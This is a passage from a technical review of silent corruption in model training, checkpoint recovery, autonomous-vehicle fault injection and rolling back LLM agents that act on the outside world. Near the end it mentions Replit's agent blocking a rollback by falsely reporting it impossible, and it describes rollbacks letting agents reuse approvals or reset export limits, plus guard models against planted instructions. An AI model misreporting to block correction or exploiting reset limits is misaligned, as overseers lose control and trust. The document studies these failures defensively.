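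Corrupted weights are much easier to detect once a model is in use, because its weights are fixed. The company with the database agent can hash the weights in memory every hour and compare the result with the hash of the original file. If a bit has flipped, the hashes will differ and the company can reload the file. This check would be useless during training, because the weights are supposed to change.

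Recent studies show why the check is worthwhile. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) injects multiple bit flips into a model's weights to imitate faults in an accelerator's memory. It warns that such faults can cause incoherent text, gradual changes of meaning and sudden breakdowns. Altenbernd and colleagues cite work by Sun and others, who found that language models were less resilient to random bit flips than researchers had assumed, and that increasing their size did not help.

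A hash of the weights doesn't catch an error in a calculation. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injects faults into individual GPU instructions, either at random or at a chosen bit or type of instruction, and traces them to parts of the model. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces LLMFI, a tool that injects faults at different stages of producing an answer. According to the paper, the error from a single flipped bit can spread through the calculation and change the model's final prediction.

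One wrong word can affect the rest of an answer because the model generates each word from the earlier ones. If an error turns customer number 812 into 813, the sentence still looks normal, and the agent may edit the wrong record. If it does, the database's next snapshot will contain the mistake, even though the model's weights are undamaged.

The company could repeat a sample of requests on a second machine and compare the answers. This works only if the software gives identical results on healthy machines. Experiments by Ma and colleagues showed that this is possible, but it requires careful configuration. The comparison also catches only hardware errors, since both machines would apply the same bad rule about namesakes.

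### Errors in the training code

Software can corrupt weights just as silently. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which monitors a training program for violations of rules the tool has learned from other programs. The paper illustrates the need for it with BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. According to the paper, the loss curve looked healthy while weights on different GPUs diverged and the checkpoints became invalid. The BLOOM team took ten days to notice the problem and another four to diagnose and fix it.

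The rules TrainCheck learns are called invariants because they should hold throughout a correct run. One might be that all copies of a weight are equal after every update. The method has three steps.

1. Run sample programs that are presumed correct, such as published tutorials, and record what they do.
2. Look for relations that hold throughout the recordings, along with the conditions under which they hold. The copies of a weight need to match only when the program is supposed to keep them in step, for example.
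3. Check the relations that apply while the new program trains, and raise an alarm when one fails.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real training errors they had reproduced, and it detected 18 within a single training iteration. Existing methods caught only two, according to the University of Michigan (2025), where the team developed TrainCheck. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. With only 20 errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 68% and 99%, assuming they were a random sample of such errors.

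These figures don't show how often TrainCheck would interrupt a healthy run, because all 20 runs contained errors. False alarms are likely when a relation held in the samples by coincidence. If every tutorial used batches of 32 examples, the tool might treat 32 as a requirement. Recording the conditions for each relation and using varied samples help reduce false alarms. As with rules for an agent's commands, a team should first count the alarms on its own healthy runs.

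Testing a model before training would miss most of these errors. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents such a test, judged that its test could not catch 15 of the 18 errors in TrainCheck's public collection. The 15 included data lost in transfers between GPUs, compiler bugs and mistakes in the training loop.

### How independent learned invariants are

TrainCheck learns from tutorials rather than from the program it guards, so it is somewhat independent of that program's bugs. If a team forgets to clear old gradients before each step, and the tutorials all clear them, TrainCheck can detect the difference.

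But the tool learns its rules from sample runs, so if a bug in a common library affects every sample, the tool treats the faulty behaviour as normal. It may never learn the rule that would expose the bug, or it may learn the opposite rule and raise an alarm when somebody fixes the library. This doesn't always happen, as the six previously unknown bugs it found show. A library bug may leave the samples unaffected because it appears only under conditions they never triggered, such as training on many GPUs at once.

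Invariants about consistency have another limit. If all copies of a weight receive the same wrong update, they still match.

A team can make the samples more independent by taking them from different authors, library versions and frameworks. Engineers can also read the most important rules and ask whether they should hold, rather than only whether they held in the samples. The team can then plant known bugs in some sample runs and check whether the tool stops detecting those bugs in new programs, which would show how much the tool depends on clean samples.

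*TTrace* (2025) compares a program that trains a model on many GPUs with a simpler reference program. It compares values inside the model because a program with a silent bug can have a loss curve and gradient sizes similar to those of a correct one. Small rounding differences are normal, so *TTrace* calculates how large they can be and looks for bigger differences. The reference program has to be correct, and the comparison may miss a fault in a routine that both programs call.

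### How a training run returns to a checkpoint

Large training runs routinely save checkpoints because machines fail so often. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, handles most failures automatically. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteRobust deals with a run whose numbers go wrong.

1. ByteRobust watches the loss and the gradients. A fivefold jump counts as a warning sign, as does NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation. If the cause isn't clear, it suspends training.
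2. It runs diagnostic and network tests on the machines. For NaN losses, each machine also performs one training step with fixed weights and inputs, and ByteRobust compares the results bit by bit.
3. It replaces any machine that fails. If none fails, it assumes a temporary fault and restarts.
4. If training fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the training code and tries once more.
5. If that doesn't help either, it replays a smaller version of the job on groups of machines to find the faulty one.

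The replay in step 5 needs only two rounds. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, ByteRobust divides them into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group containing 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. In the second round, it groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The method assumes that only one machine is at fault, which Wan and colleagues say is typical, and that the fault recurs in both rounds.

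Across 19 large jobs, only 1.23% of failures needed this last step. ByteRobust kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work up to 97% of the time. But silent corruption remained hard to handle. The GPU maker's diagnostic tool detected only 70% of the faults it should have, and in one case engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to identify the bad machines.

ByteRobust can save a checkpoint after every training step, with an overhead of less than 0.9%. It keeps backup copies on machines that it is unlikely to remove at the same time. After a failure, it restarts from the latest checkpoint that was fully copied and saved. Wan and colleagues do not describe any test of whether the weights in that checkpoint are good.

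This policy is sensible after a crash because it loses almost no work, but it is risky after silent corruption. If an error takes 100 steps on average to raise an alarm, the formula used earlier for database snapshots gives a 99.5% chance that the newest checkpoint already contains the error. A restart could then fail again even with healthy machines and correct code, and the search for the cause in steps 3 and 4 would target the wrong place. Saving at every step is still worthwhile if the run also keeps some much older checkpoints.

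### Choosing a checkpoint by the kind of failure

Wang's system, SCOUT, avoids part of this problem by choosing the checkpoint according to what went wrong. If a machine was only slow, SCOUT restores the newest checkpoint. If SCOUT has detected silent corruption, or can't reach a machine to examine it, it restores the newest verified checkpoint. After other failures, it runs its full set of hardware tests before choosing a checkpoint.

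For models whose calculations vary in shape from step to step, SCOUT needs two cycles of tests to verify a checkpoint. It saves a candidate checkpoint at the end of one full cycle and marks it as verified only after another full cycle has passed, because a processor might have started to fail after its own test in the first cycle. With 40 tests, one every 20 steps, a cycle takes 800 steps, so the newest verified checkpoint is between 800 and 1,600 steps old.

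Wang injected silent corruption into training on 16 GPUs, once for each of three ways of dividing the work. Each time, SCOUT rejected the contaminated state and restored the previous one exactly. Few other tests have checked whether a guard prevents recovery from restoring damaged weights. However, by the calculation used for conventional software, three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Wang injected the errors through software and warns against generalising the results to physical faults.

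SCOUT can verify a checkpoint whose weights are wrong. If a processor makes one wrong calculation and then works normally, the wrong gradient goes into the average that every copy of the model uses, so all the copies have the same slightly wrong weights. When SCOUT repeats a calculation, the copies agree, and it verifies the checkpoint. Its tests show that the hardware worked correctly at the time of testing, which is good evidence about a recurring defect but not about a single past error.

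Replaying real training steps could catch some of these errors. Wan and colleagues report that engineers sometimes go back several steps after changing the code and check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. A team could do the same on different machines, starting from a checkpoint it trusts. A mismatch would reveal even a one-off hardware error in the replayed steps, but replaying every step would double the compute needed for training.

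### What a checksum misses and a test can find

A checksum on a weights file detects only damage that occurs after the save. If an error changed a weight from 0.500 to 0.504 before the save, the program computes the checksum from 0.504, so later checks will not detect the error.

Bad training data are harder still to detect, because the calculation itself runs correctly. Suppose the company retrains the database agent on last month's merges, several of which wrongly combined two people with the same name. The checksums pass, all copies of the model agree in a vote, and a replay of the training gives identical weights, but those weights contain the bad rule about namesakes.

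To catch this, the company has to test what the model does. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a test after loading a checkpoint. The program runs the model on a batch of examples held out of training and compares the loss with the one recorded when the checkpoint was saved. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the program falls back to an earlier checkpoint. The paper acknowledges that a damaged model may happen to have nearly the same loss.

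This test can detect that parts of a checkpoint come from different moments, or that something changed after the save. It can't detect weights that were already bad, because the recorded loss came from the same weights. To detect those, the program has to run the test before keeping the checkpoint and compare the result with earlier checkpoints or a fixed standard. Such a test would have caught the model whose accuracy fell to zero in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. It would have missed most of the others, which performed normally.

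An average score can hide a rare but important mistake. Suppose the agent usually gets 95% of merges right, and the company tests it on 1,000 past merges, only five of which involve namesakes. Getting all five wrong would lower the score by at most 0.5 percentage points, which is less than the variation of about 0.7 points expected by chance between random samples of this size. A separate test with 200 pairs of namesakes would make the failure obvious.

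The test also needs correct answers from a source other than the training data. If the same clerks' records supply both, a model that has learned the clerks' mistakes will pass. The phone-checked merges used to measure the monitor would also work, as long as staff keep them out of training.

Testing every checkpoint would take a lot of compute if the run saves one at every step. A team can keep recent, untested checkpoints for crash recovery, test one every few hours, and keep the tested ones much longer.

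### Which driving errors disappear by themselves

Autonomous vehicles process information in stages. Perception finds objects, a world model tracks them over time, planning chooses a path, and control sets the throttle, brakes and steering. A fault in one stage does harm only if later stages pass it on.

*AVFI* (Jha, 2019) introduced a tool that injects faults into the sensors, computing and controls of a simulated car and measures effects such as how many trips it completes. Ma and colleagues cite later work on drones by Hsiao and others, who also argue for studying how silent corruption affects the whole vehicle. Testing perception alone could exaggerate or understate the danger, because it doesn't show how the rest of the system responds to a wrong result.

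*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the DriveFI study, found that a driving system was robust to single random faults. If perception briefly missed an obstacle, the world model could retain it from earlier readings. If a fault increased the throttle, the car sped up and the control software then braked to compensate.

The researchers also compared two driving systems and found that DriveAV performed better than Apollo when they removed obstacles or interfered with lane classification. They attribute this partly to the driving scenes and partly to a component, absent from Apollo, that detects free space around the car. Such a component can show that the road is blocked even when the obstacle detector has missed the object. The separate geometric detector in Perception Simplex uses the same principle.

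A self-driving car's world model and braking work best against brief faults. The world model can keep track of an obstacle through a few missed readings, but only if perception has already detected it. Braking can correct a short burst of throttle only if there is enough room. Random fault injection may therefore make a system look safer than it is, because most random faults are brief or occur when the road is clear.

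*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) describes an injector that corrupts radar and car-sensor outputs when faults are most likely to be dangerous. To identify those moments, the researchers worked out which control actions are hazardous in which situations, partly from the distance to the car ahead divided by the controlled car's speed. At 15 m/s, a gap of 90 metres is six seconds and a gap of 30 metres is two. The same throttle fault may be harmless at six seconds and cause a crash at two.

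*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate how false perceptions affect safety, regardless of which component caused them. This suits learned perception, where a bad camera, a flipped bit and a wrongly learned rule can all cause the system to miss the same obstacle.

A monitor that tracks only the car's movements will not detect a fault that later stages correct. If it also counted how often the world model fills in an obstacle that perception missed, a rising count would indicate a failing sensor before the car did anything dangerous.

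The world model's memory also makes restarting the software difficult. If the software restarts with an empty memory, the car loses its protection against missed readings. If it restores a copy that is two seconds old, a car travelling at 15 m/s has moved 30 metres since the copy was made, and the stored positions of nearby objects are out of date. The car should therefore slow down after a restart until it has observed its surroundings again.

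### Where nobody has counted corrupted saves

Nobody seems to have repeated Chandra's measurement on a learned system by injecting many faults and counting how many damaged the last checkpoint. For training hardware, Wang's tests come closest, but they are few and show only whether one guard excluded the damage. For training code, BLOOM's invalid checkpoints are a real case, but one case doesn't give a rate. The studies of model inference and driving described here measure wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour, not corrupted checkpoints.

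A useful experiment would be to inject faults at random moments in training, save checkpoints at several intervals, and restart from each one with the fault removed. Researchers would count the checkpoints that contained different weights separately from those that produced a worse model, since Ma and colleagues found that the two counts can differ greatly. Until someone does this, a designer should assume that any checkpoint saved between a training fault and its detection is corrupted.

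| Layer | Typical fault | Check that can catch it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware during training | A defective processor returns a wrong product | Repeating the calculation on another machine; a majority vote among copies | A single past error that every copy has absorbed |
| Hardware during use | A bit flips in a stored weight or in a calculation | A hash of the weights in memory; repeating some requests on another machine | A wrong but plausible word in a request that nobody repeats |
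| Framework and training code | Copies of a weight diverge | Learned invariants; a reference program | A bug that also affects the sample runs or the reference program |
| Training data | Wrong merges that the records treat as correct | Tests on separately confirmed cases | A mistake that no test case covers |
| Checkpoint storage | A truncated or damaged file | A checksum | Weights that were wrong before the save |
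| Perception | A missed obstacle | Tracking over time; a separate detector | An obstacle that both detectors keep missing |
| Planning and control | Too much throttle | Correction by braking; a separate limit on speed and distance | A lasting fault, or a brief one when the gap ahead is short |

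## Rolling back agents that have acted on the outside world

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint is riskier than restoring a training run, which changes nothing outside the data centre. Between the checkpoint and the alarm, the agent may have paid a supplier, e-mailed a customer or used up an approval. A rollback doesn't undo these actions, and it can lead the agent to repeat them.

### What each kind of checkpoint saves

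Depending on the agent product, recovery covers the framework's own records, the project's files, or a whole virtual machine. The table summarises Wu and colleagues' findings on five systems. CrewAI coordinates teams of agents, and Hermes is a general-purpose agent that edits files and runs commands.

| System | What a checkpoint holds | When the system saves it | What a rollback leaves as it is |
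|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results, pending steps | After each round of scheduled steps | Files, running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress and outputs, the agents' memory | By default, after each finished task | Files, running programs |
| Hermes | Project files of up to 10 MB each | Before the agent changes a file or runs a recognised destructive command | Running programs, larger files, all but the last turn of the conversation |
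| Cline | Project files, matched to a position in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Running programs, files outside the project |
| E2B | The sandbox's files and memory, including running programs | When the developer's program requests it | Anything the developer keeps outside the sandbox |

The timing of checkpoints also affects what an agent repeats. LangGraph reruns every step after the restored checkpoint, so a step that sends five e-mails and crashes on the fifth will send the first four again. CrewAI skips any task that its checkpoint lists as complete, but by default it doesn't checkpoint a task until the task ends. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default, so a mistake that staff discover after a week may be older than all of them.

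### Failures after a correct restore

Wu and colleagues tested what happens when recovery works exactly as documented. They used DeepSeek-V4 as the model and ran 347 tasks on each of the five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. The tasks included terminal work, database queries and a simulated household. In each run, they picked one checkpoint at random, restored it with the system's own recovery function and repeated the later steps where necessary. They looked for five kinds of failure.

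- Internal state is missing if the checkpoint omits something the agent needs. For example, a checkpoint may record that a customer list passed its checks, but not contain the list. If a crash also resets the folder, the agent goes on to use an unchecked list.
- Internal state is mismatched if the checkpoint's parts come from different moments. The conversation may report that the tests passed, while the restored files date from before the repair that made them pass.
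- An outside fact is out of date if it has changed since the checkpoint. An agent may restore a list of current employees and send a confidential document to someone who has since left.
- A replay differs if the agent takes another path the second time and that could change the outcome of the task.
- An external effect is repeated or untracked if the rollback removes the agent's only record of it. An agent that has created a password for a cloud service may create a second one, and nobody will think to cancel the first.

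The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| System | Missing state | Mismatched state | Outdated outside fact | Differing replay | Repeated or untracked effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
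| All runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could change the outcome of the task, whether or not it did, so these figures do not mean that two thirds of rollbacks end badly. They also warn against ranking the systems by these rates, since each saves at different moments. The hazards are real, though. They built attacks from 30 of the failures they found, and all 30 worked.

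Repeated and untracked effects were rare because most of the tasks changed only local files, databases or simulations, and few made lasting changes through an outside service. The 2.3% figure therefore doesn't apply to an agent that routinely sends invoices.

Agents are often rolled back because a second attempt may go better, but a replay that differs from the first attempt does harm when a decision from that attempt still applies. Suppose a clerk approves one merge, the agent crashes, and the rerun proposes a different merge under the same approval. Repeated rollbacks can also defeat a check that involves chance. Suppose an agent tests a program on a random sample of cases, and each sample has an 80% chance of exposing a certain bug. If the agent crashes before recording each failed test, it tests again after each rollback and releases the program after the first pass. With up to three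 samples, the chance that the bug is missed rises from 20% to 49%.

Facts in an agent's saved state often become outdated because they are worded vaguely. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on when they were read. The most common were "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). A note that an offer "is valid now" can be false after a rollback. If the note instead says the offer "is valid until 14 May 2026", it can be checked against the calendar.

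### Why a whole-sandbox snapshot fixes only the internal failures

E2B briefly pauses the sandbox and copies its files and memory together. The copy therefore captures everything inside at the same moment, which explains why no state was missing or mismatched. Since none of the 347 runs had these failures, the true rate for similar tasks is probably below 0.9%.

This result depends on keeping the agent's conversation and task list in the sandbox. If a company runs the agent in a separate program that sends commands to the sandbox, restoring the sandbox alone leaves a conversation that still describes changes the files no longer contain. Hermes has a similar problem because it can restore files from several turns ago but removes only the last turn of the conversation.

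A snapshot can't include a bank's ledger or a staff list that another department maintains. It also doesn't guarantee that the model's next answer will be the same, because the software generates that answer again after the restore.

The parts of a snapshot can also match each other and all be wrong, as they would be in a snapshot taken after the Keller merge. Wu and colleagues did not inject faults into the tasks, so their result shows only that the parts of an E2B snapshot agree.

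### Paying a supplier twice, or not at all

Suppose an agent has to pay a £500 invoice. It must send a payment request to the bank and save a record that the invoice is paid.

If the agent pays first and crashes before saving, the restored record lists the invoice as unpaid. The agent pays again, and the supplier receives £1,000. If the agent saves first and crashes before paying, the restored record lists the invoice as paid, and the supplier receives nothing. Neither order is safe, because the bank and the checkpoint store are separate systems and the agent can always crash between the two steps.

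Wu and colleagues tested both orders, acting first and saving a checkpoint first, on 96 workflows (30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources). They caused a failure in the gap between the two steps and resumed from the latest checkpoint. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 workflows (93.8%), and saving first did so in 93 (96.9%). These rates apply only to crashes in the gap, and most crashes happen at other times. A hypothetical agent that made 10,000 payments a month, with a two-second gap in each, would spend 0.8% of its time in the gap. If it crashed once a day, about three crashes a year would happen there.

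Rollback after an alarm affects far more payments than a crash does. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at 10:12 and staff restore the 10:00 checkpoint. The rollback removes every save made after 10:00, so the agent's records list all payments from those twelve minutes as unpaid, whether it saved before or after paying. If the agent made 40 payments, it may make all 40 again. The Save-work rule doesn't prevent this, since it permits repeated output.

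### Request identifiers that survive a rollback

One remedy is to attach a unique reference to each request so that the bank can recognise and ignore a repeat. Agent frameworks already advise developers to make outside calls safe to retry. *ACRFence* points out that this advice assumes the second request will be identical to the first. A conventional program usually repeats its request exactly, but a language model writes a new request when it retries.

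In the paper's experiment, the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, made transfers through a simulated bank that rejected duplicate references. After each restore, the agent invented a new reference, so the bank accepted the repeated transfer as a new one. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. Ten trials are few, but they put the true rate of duplicates after a restore above about 74%. Having the model always choose the most probable word does not reliably prevent duplicates, because rounding differences in graphics processors can change its output between runs.

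The surrounding program should therefore create the reference. It can build the reference from the purpose of the payment, such as "invoice 2231, instalment 1", rather than from the request's wording, so that a reworded request carries the same reference. The bank should also refuse a request that reuses a reference with a different amount or payee, because someone needs to find out which version was right. The designer has to check how long the bank keeps references, since a rollback may go back further than that.

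Rolling back an agent can also let it reuse a single-use approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. If staff then restore a checkpoint from before the deletion, the approval appears unused in the agent's context, and the agent could apply it to another customer. In two trials with a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine, both second uses succeeded. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt at reuse.

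### Transactions, effect records and compensation

A transaction makes several changes take effect together or not at all. If the agent's progress record is in the customer database, one transaction can cover both a merge and the entry recording that it is done, so a crash can't leave one without the other. A bank will not normally join a transaction in another organization's database, so payments need a different mechanism.

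For payments, the program can keep an effect record, a log outside the recovery boundary. Before sending a request, the program writes "about to pay invoice 2231" and the payment reference in the log, and it adds the bank's confirmation afterwards. After a crash or rollback, the program looks up each payment before making it.

- If the log has no entry, the program can pay.
- If the log has both entries, the payment went through and the program must not repeat it.
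- If the log has only the first entry, the program asks the bank whether a payment with that reference exists. If the bank can't answer, a clerk has to find out.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks proposals just before release. The system rejects outdated proposals and sends the rest through a queue in which sending an entry twice has the same effect as sending it once.

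*ACRFence* proposes a log that needs less programming. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the logged ones. If two calls mean the same thing, the agent gets the logged response and the call does not run again. If they differ in substance, for instance in the recipient, the mechanism blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists this mechanism as a prototype, but the *ACRFence* paper states that its evaluation does not yet include an implementation. The comparison would also be difficult in ordinary cases, since two £500 payments to one supplier in one week may be a duplicate or may cover two separate invoices. Comparing the invoice numbers distinguishes these cases without a model.

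Another option is to hold outside actions in a queue until a check has passed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites work in which such a queue reduced irreversible mistakes. Rollback should delete unsent actions from the discarded period, or they will go out later, but it must keep the effect record of those already sent. A queue doesn't help when the agent needs the result of an action, such as a booking number, before it can continue.

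Once an action has gone out, the only option left is compensation, a second action that makes up for the first. Planarian, one of the systems covered in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions during a rollback. A refund compensates reasonably well for a duplicate payment, although it can itself fail or run twice and so needs its own reference. An apology to the two Kellers doesn't change the fact that they have read the invoice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that none of the recovery systems it reviews removes the need to reconcile actions that outside services have already received.

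### Restoring context and files together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) presents a recovery system for agents that work on files. The system saves the agent's context and project folder before every call to the model. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note on what it has learned. The system restores the context and folder from that checkpoint, adds the note and lets the agent continue. It reads the retained steps from a log instead of running them again, so their outside effects don't recur.

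The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with an ordered list of hidden checks. After every failed submission, the agent learned which check had failed first. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it carried on after a failure, 78.0% when it started over with notes on its failures, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. A safety model that could block any action it judged unsafe cut the completion rate to 34.1%, another example of how much needless stopping can hurt performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain from AgentRewind was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

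One task shows why AgentRewind helps. The agent had to repair a software library and then run a program that listed a collection of image files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged and were not to be altered, but the agent ran the program in the wrong mode and overwrote them. An agent that carried on from there could not recreate the files exactly. An agent that started again recovered the files but lost its repairs, and failed in all 26 new attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs, and completed the task with the help of a note warning against the wrong mode.

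The most useful results for a designer come from removing one part of AgentRewind at a time.

| What the system restored or kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Context, files and the note | 87.8% |
| Context and the note, but not the files | 43.9% |
| Files and the note, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Context and files, but no note | 51.2% |
| Nothing (the agent carried on) | 62.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not rolling back. The restored context describes files that no longer exist in that form, the same mismatch that Wu and colleagues found in Hermes and Cline. Restoring everything without a note was also worse than not rolling back, probably because the agent repeated its mistake. This fits Gumaan's finding that deleting a failed call from the context made exact repeats more common.

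AgentRewind needs a reliable signal that something is wrong. The hidden checks provided that signal in these tests, but the Keller merge has no such check until a monitor compares the records. Even with the signal, recovery often fails. Of 50 runs that were already stuck, 30% recovered when rewound and 8% recovered when left to continue.

AgentRewind also doesn't undo network requests or calls to outside services. Within the project folder, it doesn't restore files that hold passwords and other secrets, so a setting the agent changed in one of them stays changed after the rollback.

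### When a note carries the error back

A note from the failed attempt helps if it describes what happened, but does harm if it presents the abandoned state as current. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) bases its recovery method on this distinction. The notes hold the goal, facts about how the environment works, a history of earlier attempts and the reason for the last failure. They leave out the agent's current situation, which comes only from the restored checkpoint. After a rollback, "In the last attempt I found a key in the desk" is still true, but "I have the key" is not. If the agent itself had put the key in the desk, even the location is out of date, so the method treats such observations as history to verify again.

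On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 completed 67.9% of tasks with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone, and 76.8% with both. Most of the gain came from combining the two, as it did with AgentRewind.

The note should be based on the monitor's evidence, because the agent's own account may repeat its mistake. After the Keller merge, the agent might write, "Merged two duplicate records for Maria Keller; the invoice alarm was probably a formatting problem." That is a history of the attempt, but it contains the bad rule about namesakes and would lead the agent to merge the records again. The monitor's evidence would instead support a note such as, "Restored the database at 10:20. The payment provider has different customer numbers for these two records."

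The error can also return without any note. To save time, an inference server, the machine that runs the model, may store intermediate calculations from text it has already read. In Shah and Kathrotia's audit of seven open models, calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly in sessions that stay open across a rollback, so the simplest precaution is to start a new session.

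### Memory, and who triggers the rollback

Many agents keep a long-term memory for use in later tasks. If a rollback restores the files but not this memory, a false entry survives and the agent acts on it again. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes memory in each snapshot. AgentRewind, by contrast, deliberately preserves its notes through every rollback. The two designs are compatible if the rollback restores the agent's memory along with everything else, and the guard keeps its own record of the failure somewhere the agent can't write.

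A rollback must also leave the guard's other records unchanged. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a separate store for active approvals and the audit log. Counters need the same protection. If a rule allows the agent to export 500 customer records a day and a rollback resets the count, the agent can export another 500 after every rollback.

In SafeHarness, a second language model, rather than the agent, determines when to roll back. It checks suspicious tool calls before they run. If it attributes a call to planted instructions, SafeHarness blocks the call, restores the latest checkpoint and takes away the agent's most dangerous tools. Further attacks remove more tools, until the agent can only read. After a run of safe actions, five for example, the agent regains one level of tool access.

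This design has gaps for ordinary mistakes. A mistake such as the Keller merge isn't an attack, so SafeHarness would at most block the call and restrict the agent. If the second model approved the merge, a later alarm about the invoice would not trigger a rollback, because only a verdict on a proposed call triggers one. The latest checkpoint may already contain the planted text. Five safe actions are also weak evidence of recovery, since an agent that gets 5% of merges wrong has a 77% chance of getting five in a row right.

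Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks, running each without an attack and under five kinds of attack. For one common agent design, the share of unsafe runs fell from 51.2% to 28.7%. That drop reflects all of SafeHarness's defences, so it doesn't show how much rollback contributed. In an agent design with a persistent memory, about 56% of runs with a fabricated conversation history remained unsafe. The fabricated history was in the context from the start, so every checkpoint probably contained it.

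The experiments used simulated tools, and GPT-4o-mini was both the second model in SafeHarness and the judge that scored the runs. An unsafe action that it missed could therefore pass the guard and then count as safe in the results. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may share blind spots, and added rule-based checks to the scoring.

Letting the agent trigger a rollback works when a failed test shows that it is stuck, as in AgentRewind. In Yu and colleagues' system, the agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer decides whether to roll back and also inspects the work on its own schedule. With DeepSeek-V3, this system completed 76.8% of the ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 73.4% when reviews took place only at the agent's request. Combining the agent's requests with reviews at fixed intervals caused more rollbacks and completed only 69.0%. An older method, GA-Rollback, rolled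 back about three times per task and completed 53.5%, well below the rate with no recovery. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agent, so it may miss the same mistakes.

A monitor or a person with evidence independent of the agent should decide whether to roll back actions that have outside effects. The agent can request a rollback, but it shouldn't be able to order one, or to block one by reporting that rollback is impossible, as Replit's agent did.

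### Deciding whether the agent may resume

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) judges the choice of restore point separately from the result. Restoring a checkpoint that a company's rules exclude is the wrong choice even if the repair succeeds. Staff should therefore leave the fallback in control, and not restart the agent, until they can answer every question in the following list.

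1. When did the fault take effect, according to evidence that did not come from the agent? For the Keller merge, the database log shows 10:02.
2. Is the restore point earlier than that, and has it passed a check that would reveal this fault? The 10:00 snapshot qualifies if it still has two Kellers with two payment numbers.
3. Do the agent's context, files, memory and database all date from the same moment, and has the model started a new session?
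4. What did the agent do to the outside world after the restore point? Staff mark each action as completed, not sent or unknown, and settle the unknown ones with the bank or mail provider. The misdirected invoice needs a message to both customers.
5. Which completed actions could the agent repeat, and what will stop it? Each one needs an entry in the effect record and a reference that the receiving service will recognise.
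6. Which outside facts has the agent saved that may have changed? It should read prices, permissions and customer details again.
7. Do the used approvals, export counts and alarms still stand? If the rollback reset any of them, staff have to correct them by hand.
8. What will be different this time? For the Keller merge, a clerk handles the form.
9. Does the note about the failed attempt contain only history and confirmed facts?
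10. How much may the agent do at first, and how many more rollbacks may it have? It might propose merges for a clerk to approve until a checked sample shows that it handles namesakes correctly. A second alarm for the same reason should stop it until someone has fixed the cause.
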